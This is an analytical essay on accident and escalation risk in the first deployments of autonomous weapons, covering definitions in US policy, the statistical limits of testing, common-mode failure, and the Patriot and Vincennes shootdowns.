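# Uncertainty and Accident Risk in the First Deployments of Autonomous Weapons

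## Autonomous weapons, first deployments and the three uncertainties

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have owned a few kinds for decades, mainly guns and missiles that shoot down whatever is about to hit a ship or a base. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wrote in an April 2026 paper that such weapons have been in use for about half a century, but that how they are built and where militaries want to use them are changing. Engineers used to write a weapon's targeting rules by hand, but now they increasingly train the software on data. Militaries also want to use these weapons in ground combat and in cities, as well as in the open sky.

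Whoever first deploys an autonomous weapon has test results but hardly any record of its performance in combat, and opponents have even less information. The technology also changes so fast that neither side can be sure what the other might build next year. Some argue that this uncertainty leads to accidents and misjudged responses. Others argue that it makes commanders careful, and that states usually don't fight over military accidents. Weighing these views requires careful definitions, and "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

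### Who picks the target

Autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, but the American definition has become a common point of reference. It comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ..." from its operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that this wording, issued in January 2023, preserves the 2012 definition. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews.

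Under this definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its sensors, because a person at a distance chooses the target and fires. But a crewed warship can carry an autonomous weapon.

A supervised autonomous weapon is one that a person watches and can stop while it operates. The Pentagon still counts it as autonomous because it does not wait for the person's consent. Many writers call this arrangement "human on the loop" and reserve "human in the loop" for weapons that need a person's approval before they attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* before the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous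 weapons in 2023. The paper explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

Software that only recommends targets is a separate case. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System sifts drone footage and other intelligence for possible targets, and people decide what to do about them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) objects to defining autonomous weapons by the munition alone. It argues that the lethal decision is moving into the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets, so a definition that people read as being about drones will miss where the decision is made. This is a good point, but it is mostly about how people read the definition. Command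 software and a missile together select and attack a target if no person approves it, but not if a person approves each target, however hurriedly.

### Three test cases

The American Phalanx is a radar-guided, rapid-fire cannon that serves as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it detects a fast-approaching object, classes it as a threat and fires without anyone pulling a trigger for each burst, which makes it an autonomous weapon. It is a supervised one when a sailor at the console can cut it off, provided the design lets the operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". However, a sailor may not be able to do much in the few seconds before a missile hits.

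The Pentagon exempts guns like this from senior review if they are supervised, fire at materiel and not at people, and defend a crewed platform or base against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. Even critics accept such weapons in some cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, but excludes time-critical defences.

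The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a radar and then dives into it. The user decides where to send it but may not know about the radar it attacks. Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the definition in the Pentagon's directive, but the directive's glossary supports classifying it as autonomous more firmly. Under the glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and that phrase excludes general classes and types of target. A particular flight of enemy aircraft therefore qualifies as a specific target group, but enemy radars in general do not.

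The boundary blurs in places. A weapon's category can depend on a probability. For example, a homing missile that locks on only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its users use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. Just Security adds a case that the directive leaves open. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the lone tanks nearby are still the group that the commander picked.

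A drone that a pilot steers until software takes over the final approach is usually not an autonomous weapon. On earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, the operator flew the aircraft, selected the target and gave up control only at the final dive. The guidance could then keep pursuing that target even if the radio link failed. The Pentagon counts this kind of terminal guidance as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, provided the operator decides what to attack. The weapon stays semi-autonomous only while the software pursues the target the pilot chose. If it loses one truck behind a tree line and dives on another, it has selected a target itself. Some drones used in combat already come close to selecting their own targets, including those in Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, whose software could identify and prioritise targets after the signal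 dropped.

The same hardware can also be autonomous or not, depending on how it is used. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security concludes that what makes a weapon autonomous is partly the choice to let it act alone. An opponent would struggle to tell which choice had been made, because a setting or a standing order isn't visible from outside the drone.

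### When a deployment is early

Early deployment is the period when a weapon is in use but its owner and opponents have little combat experience with it. Even a gun that has been at sea for forty years re-enters this period when it gets newly trained recognition software, because its crews learned how the old software behaved.

Similarly, under the Pentagon's review rules, an earlier approval does not cover a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. Only the first of these is a change to the weapon itself. An unaltered weapon can become new again when its owner sends it somewhere else or the enemy adapts. Trained software is especially vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those in which it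 is used. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany.

Two features of the directive affect how long the early period lasts. First, developers must show before fielding that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but a large enough correction makes part of the earlier record obsolete. Second, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, so a war may bring new weapons into use when there is least time to examine them.

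The owner and the opponent may be at different stages. An owner who loads new software knows that the aircraft's old record no longer fully applies, but the opponent sees the same aircraft and may still expect it to behave as before.

### Horowitz's argument and what follows from it

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who later headed the Pentagon office in charge of the directive, connected these problems in *When Speed Kills* (2019). He asked how two properties of autonomous weapons could affect arms races, deterrence, crises and wartime escalation. The weapons may act faster than people can, and they may leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield. He argued that both properties interact with a large uncertainty about military AI. Part of that uncertainty concerns the "range of the possible", or what the technology can do at all.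 The rest comes from the opacity of the programming, which makes it hard to tell what a particular system will do.

A toy calculation, not Horowitz's own, shows why the interaction matters. Suppose a weapon attacks *r* targets a minute, a share *p* of its attacks fall on things the user did not mean to hit, and somebody needs *T* minutes to notice and stop it. The expected number of mistaken attacks is then

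*r* × *p* × *T*.

Speed raises *r*, and weaker human control raises *T*. A commander who knows *p* can choose *r* and *T* accordingly. At two attacks a minute and ten minutes to intervene, an error share of 1% gives 0.2 mistaken attacks on average, and an error share of 10% gives two. In early deployment the commander may not know which error share is closer to the truth, and a wrong guess does more harm when the weapon attacks faster or humans have less control over it.

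Some systems are more opaque than others. Older systems such as the Patriot air-defence missile run on explicit if-then rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why a given input led to a given output. Patriot batteries still shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A trained neural network contains no such list of rules, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular output. The difference hardly matters to an opponent, who normally cannot read the code of either.

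Horowitz's two sources of uncertainty become three separate uncertainties when we ask who is ignorant of what. His abstract does not list them this way, but they follow from it.

For a weapon's owner, opacity is uncertainty about the weapon's reliability, meaning the probability that it does what its user intends under stated conditions. Developers, testers, commanders and operators all face this uncertainty, but to different degrees. For example, a developer may know of a weakness that the crew in the field has never heard about.

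Because autonomous weapons are opaque, each side is unsure how its opponent's systems will react to jamming, a warning shot or a ship that comes too close, and whether a person is in control at all. Candour can reduce this uncertainty but cannot eliminate it, because an owner who is unsure how a weapon will behave cannot fully explain its behaviour to others.

Everyone is uncertain about which capabilities are available, including governments that own no autonomous weapons and the companies that build them. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) thought that uncertainty about where the technology was heading magnified every other problem they examined.

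The same paper makes an early version of the case for caution. It described machine learning as too immature to run high-risk tasks without human control and predicted that risk-averse bureaucracies would be slow to adopt it, above all in nuclear operations. The exception was states that fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike, which might accept riskier kinds of autonomy. The decision to keep the Altius under human control fits the prediction of caution. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which calls for AI adoption at "wartime speed", fits it much less well, at least outside the nuclear field.

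### Accident, miscalculation and escalation

Writers on autonomous weapons often use "accident" for several different events. In the examples below, two rival navies patrol the same strait, and one of them uses armed autonomous boats.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A harmful event that nobody intended | A boat's steering software fails and the boat rams a fishing vessel. |
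| Unintended engagement | An attack on a target the human user did not mean to attack | A boat's software takes a coastguard cutter for a missile boat and fires on it. |
| Miscalculation | A deliberate decision based on a false belief about capabilities, intentions or likely responses | An admiral sends a frigate close to a boat in the mistaken belief that it cannot fire without a person's approval. |
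| Accidental escalation | A conflict grows because of an act that nobody in authority intended | A boat sinks the cutter by mistake, and the rival navy sinks the boat's mother ship in return. |
| Inadvertent escalation | A conflict grows because an intended act crossed a line the actor did not know the opponent had drawn | A government orders its forces to jam the boats, unaware that its rival regards jamming as an armed attack, and the rival replies with missiles. |

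An unintended engagement is one kind of accident. The Department of Defense defines it more broadly than the table does, to include unacceptable collateral damage around a target the commander meant to hit. The department counts human error, decoys, jamming and unforeseen battlefield situations among the causes of "failure", alongside malfunctions and coding errors. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job.

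The two kinds of escalation here follow Horowitz and colleagues, who distinguish a state that escalates unintentionally from one that escalates unknowingly. They also observed that accidents had often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation, which is reason enough to treat an accident separately from its aftermath. Miscalculation can happen without an accident. In the admiral's case, the boat may work perfectly, and more testing by its owner would not have corrected the admiral's belief about it.

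## What testing can show about a weapon's reliability

An owner can reduce its uncertainty about a new weapon by testing it, though more slowly than one might expect. Suppose the weapon fails in a share *p* of engagements and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate only if a weapon that bad would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the solution of

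(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *n* is large, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation of the 95% upper bound the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the owner can't exclude a failure rate just under 1%. Over 5,000 engagements, a 1% rate would mean about 50 failures. The weapon's actual failure rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, the owner needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at ten trials a day.

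One failure in 300 trials raises the bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Developers will usually fix the fault, but strictly speaking the repaired weapon is a new one with no trials yet. If testers divide 300 trials without a failure evenly among ten conditions, such as snow, smoke and dusk, each condition gets 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. A commander about to fight in snow therefore has much weaker evidence than the total suggests.

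A weapon can fail by ignoring a real target as well as by making an unintended engagement. Testers can calculate a separate bound for attacks on the wrong target, but only from trials in which the weapon had an opportunity to make that mistake. For example, three hundred flights over a range containing only a tank provide no evidence about whether the weapon would attack a bus.

Simulation makes 30,000 trials affordable. The resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to simulated conditions, so the owner needs separate evidence that the simulation resembles combat.

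### Where combat differs from the test range

The bound applies to combat only if the trials resemble a random sample of the engagements the weapon will face. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the US military tried to track refugees with its Maven software. Maven's image recognition was trained on data from the war in Afghanistan and proved of little use, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, so the military added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. A weapon with the same weakness might recognise tanks well against sand but confuse them with snow-covered lorries. People reviewing Maven's output could see that it was poor, but an autonomous weapon may attack before anyone has checked its output.

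Even a small share of combat in unfamiliar conditions can push a weapon's failure rate above the upper bound estimated from testing. Suppose a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, all in familiar conditions, but 10% of its combat engagements happen in unfamiliar ones, where it fails 20% of the time. Even if it never fails in familiar conditions, its overall failure rate is 2%, double the 1% bound from the trials.

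An enemy can also create the unfamiliar conditions deliberately. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes how researchers put a pattern of tape on a stop sign that caused image-recognition software to classify it, with high confidence, as a speed-limit sign. A painted pattern might similarly cause a weapon's software to classify a tank as a bus. Random testing is very unlikely to reveal this weakness. If one pattern in a million causes the error, 300 trials with random patterns will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who finds that pattern can paint it on every tank. Testers can search for such patterns themselves, but if they find none, how much that shows depends on how well they searched, and the 3/*n* formula doesn't apply.

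The software's own confidence is not a reliable guide to whether it is right. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses an experiment with neural networks that could generally identify objects as well as people can. The networks labelled images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence.

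Before a weapon is built, an enemy could tamper with the images used to train its software and cause it to classify a certain type of civilian vehicle as military. If the testers draw their test images from the same corrupted collection, the weapon will pass the tests despite this error.

Software updates make old test results unreliable. An update that helps a weapon find tanks under camouflage nets might also cause it to mistake farm machinery under tarpaulins for tanks, and the previous version's clean record is no evidence against that. If a team releases an update every month and can fly 100 trials a month, it can at best show that each version's failure rate is below about 3% before sending it into combat, however many years of testing came before. Replaying recorded sensor footage through the new software is a cheap partial remedy. It is good at catching old mistakes that have come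 back, but a pass becomes weaker evidence if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes on the same footage.

Tests can also miss situations that nobody thought to include. Suppose a farmer tows an abandoned tank home behind a tractor. The software correctly recognises a tank on the road, and the attack kills the farmer. Even 300 randomly chosen trials have a 74% chance of missing a situation that arises once in 1,000 engagements, but it would come up about five times in 5,000 engagements.

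Testers can miss even an obvious condition. Eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Scharre points out that anyone could have anticipated the crossing, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it.

The size of modern software makes such surprises likely. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most may be harmless. NASA got the errors in its space shuttle code down to zero, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and the process was too laborious for anything much larger. These figures probably understate the problem for trained software,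 since a network can learn a wrong association even if its code has no errors.

### One flaw in every copy

The F-22s failed together because they all ran the same software. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one flaw makes many copies of a system fail together. An average failure rate doesn't show this danger. Suppose an owner has 100 copies of a weapon, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The copies might fail independently, perhaps because of loose wires, or they might share a software flaw that the day's conditions have a 1% chance of triggering. The average is one failure a day in both cases, but when the shared flaw is triggered, all 100 copies fail at once.

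| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

The force with the shared flaw has no failures on 99% of days. For weeks it will probably look more reliable than the force with the loose wires, which has at least one failure on most days, and an owner in early deployment could easily be misled.

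Common-mode failure also reduces what the owner learns from each trial. Suppose testers fly 100 copies on each of three mornings and see no failures. If the danger is loose wires, the 300 clean flights bound the failure rate at 1%. If the danger is a flaw that certain weather triggers in every copy, the testers have only three independent trials and can't exclude a failure rate of 60%. They could lower that figure by testing on more mornings, but not by flying more copies each morning.

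Real forces fall between the two columns. Copies of a weapon wear out separately, and they may meet different weather and enemies on the same day. An owner could also run different recognition software on different parts of the force so that a single flaw would not affect them all, but each program would then need its own trials.

### How much damage before a person regains control

Scharre's 2016 paper covers the consequences of failure as well as its probability. He argues that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends on its damage potential, which is how much damage it could do between when it starts to go wrong and when a person regains control or the weapon stops by itself. Damage potential grows with the length of that period, the speed of attack, the size of the warhead, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can cover. Because copies of a weapon share software flaws,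 he wants armed forces to add up the damage potential of all the copies operating at one time.

He illustrates the argument with weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor, and supposes that a fault makes the sensor mistake civilian radars for enemy ones. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its user already knows about or suspects. It would do harm only if a civilian radar happened to be in its view during that time. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to come across a civilian radar, and its users may be unable to recall it, but it carries one warhead and can hit only one wrong target.

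Scharre then imagines a reusable drone with several missiles. Its sensor has the same error rate whether or not a person must approve each target. If approval is required, the person can refuse further approvals after the first mistake. If the drone is fully autonomous, it could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking civilian radars until it ran out of missiles.

Limits on area and search time make a faulty weapon less likely to encounter something it should not attack, and a limit on ammunition restricts how many mistakes it can make. A hundred single-use Harpies with a shared flaw could hit at most 100 wrong targets, while a hundred drones with six missiles each could hit 600. Limits on target type reduce the harm from a typical mistake. Scharre considers a weapon that attacks only tanks or radars less hazardous to civilians than one that attacks people, other things being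 equal.

These limits are especially useful in early deployment because they work even when the owner doesn't know the failure rate. A weapon with one warhead can't make two mistaken attacks, whether its error rate is 1% or 50%. Physical limits such as fuel and ammunition are also more dependable than limits in software. For example, a weapon that relies on satellite navigation to stay inside a permitted area may leave it if an enemy feeds it a false position.

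The limits make a weapon less useful militarily. The Harpy is meant to find radars in unknown positions, and a missile that searches for only a few minutes is poorly suited to that. Scharre accepts that autonomy may have advantages where an enemy jams communications or where people react too slowly, and he asks armed forces to weigh these advantages against the risk.

His preference for human approval assumes that the person will notice a failure and know what to do. He admits that this may happen only after the weapon has done some harm, so he presents the person mainly as a way to limit damage, not as a guarantee against it. He does not expect better testing to remove the need for such limits. He relies on normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems with closely linked parts will eventually fail in ways their designers did not foresee.

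### What American rules require

The United States combines testing with approval by senior officials. The Department of Defense presents the senior review in Directive 3000.09 as an addition to the extensive testing it requires for every weapon.

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told the news site Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. The site inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or officials had granted waivers. After the 2023 revision, the site still could not tell whether any weapon had ever been reviewed. The review may have discouraged risky proposals, but that is hard to check from outside.

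The U.S. Congress has since addressed the waivers in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The section, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, also amends an earlier law on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons to cover legal reviews. Notification makes it harder to skip the senior review quietly, but it does not set a required number of trials or a standard for passing them.

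The White House's June 2026 memorandum ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It also called for a test range for military and intelligence uses of AI, if Congress funds it.

A single failure rate does not distinguish reliability from robustness. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A weapon could have an excellent reliability record and very little robustness. The 3/*n* bound measures reliability, while distribution shift and deception threaten robustness.

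A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary, concerned that a rapid rewrite of the directive might compress testing. Congress was already working on its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would write the Pentagon's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic settings "against adaptive adversaries", a requirement that directly addresses the problem of deception. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

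The same draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If near misses are more common than accidents, recording them would give an owner useful data long before enough accidents had happened to estimate a rate. Units might also learn from the record about flaws that have already appeared in another unit's copies of the weapon.

The test office may struggle to do all this. Liang noted that the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version of the bill was less specific and left more decisions to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate rules would become law.

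On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It has sections on regional test hubs, an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes, and corridors for testing small drones. More places to test would allow more trials in more kinds of terrain. But the value of those trials also depends on how closely they resemble combat, and the Senate committee's criteria were more demanding on that point than the House committee's instructions.

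### Certification before a contract

In its April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require AI systems to be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. A system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. Its developer would also supply a model card, a standard document describing the system's training data, gaps in that data, the conditions in which testers have validated the system, and its known failure modes. The card would also list uses for which the system is not certified, so that commanders would know them before combat.

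The argument for acting this early is that many of the choices that determine whether people can oversee a weapon, including its training data, are largely fixed by the time it reaches a unit. A card would have been useful in the Maven case because users in Ukraine could have read that the training images came from Afghanistan before they relied on the software.

Certification has limits too. Before a contract there may be only a prototype, so the evidence will often come from simulation or a small number of trials. Developers can list only the failure modes they know about, and the F-22's makers would not have listed crossing the date line. A card also goes out of date with the first large software update unless someone repeats the tests. The proposal would therefore help most with distribution shift, where the gap in the data is often visible in advance, and less with deception or unforeseen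 situations. Each card would be more informative if it gave the number of independent trials in each condition, because commanders could then calculate the bound for the conditions they face.

### The comparison with soldiers

Human soldiers are also unreliable. Scharre acknowledges that they misidentify targets, fire on their own side and sometimes commit atrocities. Armies don't require recruits to complete 30,000 trials without a failure before giving them rifles, so it can seem unfair to require the same of a machine. Scharre even allows that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control.

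He replies that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make the same mistake, but thousands of copies of a program might. This is convincing for errors caused by tiredness or panic, but less so for errors caused by shared information. If a briefing puts an enemy headquarters in the wrong building, every crew that trusts it may attack that building. Armies also have long experience of how soldiers go wrong and have built training and supervision around it, while the owner of a new autonomous weapon has no such experience yet.

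A fair comparison would put soldiers, the autonomous weapon, and the same weapon with human approval through the same scenarios, with the same sensor data, rules of engagement and time pressure. The scenarios would have to include decoys and civilians. Testers would count each arrangement's attacks on wrong targets and its hits on real ones, since a weapon that never fires makes no mistaken attacks. They would need many different crews and settings to see whether mistakes happen singly or in clusters. If the autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes on average but made them a hundred at a time, whether to choose it would depend on how much worse its owner considers one large disaster than many small ones.

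Testers would need about 2,300 scenarios for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% error rate at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the trial would probably underestimate the error rates in combat for every arrangement, because soldiers think more clearly when nobody is shooting at them and the weapon would not yet have been used against an enemy who had studied it.

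## What accidents with earlier automated weapons teach

Armed forces have used highly automated air defences in combat since the 1980s. In the best-documented accidents, the American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly jets in 2003, and the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. None of the software in these cases learned from data, but the crews faced much the same problem as people supervising a new autonomous weapon, because they had only minutes to interpret a computer's picture of the sky.

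### The Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot crew can choose between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the automatic mode came from an older system called Safeguard. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years of experience with such systems. Safeguard was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley calls its software too "brittle" for those conditions, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

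When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles launched at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those launched at Israel. However, *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a congressional report that put the share below 9%. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

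The Army returned from combat convinced that automatic mode worked. Hawley argued for caution in 1992 and wrote a paper on the dangers, but the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. A military can evidently misread a short combat record as easily as a clean test record.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings.

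The Tornado's descent matched the flight profile that Patriot's software used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

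Several things had gone wrong before that minute. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have queried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace and may explain why the codes were missing.

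Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found that the jet's failed IFF had led Patriot to misidentify it. The British board agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the shootdown, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and its crew. The British list is more useful to weapon designers because aircraft transponders will sometimes fail, and a safe system has to cope when they do.

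### The F-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor was a new type that uses its own seeker to steer into the target. The seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

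UPI (2003) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, had named American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home, so the danger was known among aircrew. The precaution that commanders took after the first accident also contributed to the second, because it meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA, says instead that the system mistook the aircraft itself for a ballistic missile and recommended an attack, which an operator approved despite having information that it was not a missile. If Lewis is right, the operator trusted the machine too much, but if Hawley is right, nobody on the ground made a considered decision to fire, and a clear display of the current mode might have helped more than a sceptical operator. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises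 the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. A *Washington Post* report of December 2004, preserved in the AI Incident Database, also describes an investigation that focused on operators at two Patriot batteries, which the military took more than 20 months to release.

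The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That probably prevented further mistakes, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. But Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask permission before one lands.

### A low error rate and a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Crews also engaged the two friendly jets, so 2 of their 11 engagements (18%) were mistakes. Other writers count three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, because they include one in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him.

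Coalition aircraft also flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. Both figures are correct, and the difference between them explains much of what happened. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. If software mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would raise one false alarm for every real missile, so half of its alarms would be wrong. In a mass missile attack with few aircraft flying, the same software's alarms would almost always be right. The board concluded that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war.

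By the 3/*n* bound, ruling out an error rate of one in 20,000 flights would take about 60,000 trials without a failure. But a component that fails often can reveal a danger long before the whole system has failed enough times to measure its error rate. The Army had enough evidence to know that something was wrong because the encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

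The board wanted to give operators more control to prevent more shootdowns. Hawley is less hopeful about that because he holds that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. The general who asked him to investigate had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also holds that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. He still supports automatic modes against mass missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators. For other uses, he wants crews who have practised on hard cases and know that the system can be wrong.

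### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system could track and classify aircraft and match weapons to them. This was the first time an Aegis cruiser had fought. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American warship, the USS Stark, and the Navy had since given captains more freedom to fire.

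The crew of the Vincennes took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent warnings, which the airliner's pilot probably never heard, and reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. Four minutes after it appeared on the radar, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had supplied accurate data and mainly blamed human error under stress. They thought the crew had expected an attack and unconsciously fitted the evidence to that expectation. Some later writers cite the case as an example of "under-trust", in which people ignore correct information from a machine. Events aboard the frigate USS Sides offer some support for this view. Its captain received the same data through a link with the Vincennes and decided that the aircraft was not behaving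 like an attacker.

*Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines the earlier design of the Aegis display, which did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work this out during battle by comparing altitudes from different moments, either in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

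Hindsight can distort memories like Jaffe's, but Ding also cites evidence from before the accident. Government auditors, who began examining Aegis in September 1987, found that the tests took place on land and that crews could often guess when and from where a mock attack would come.

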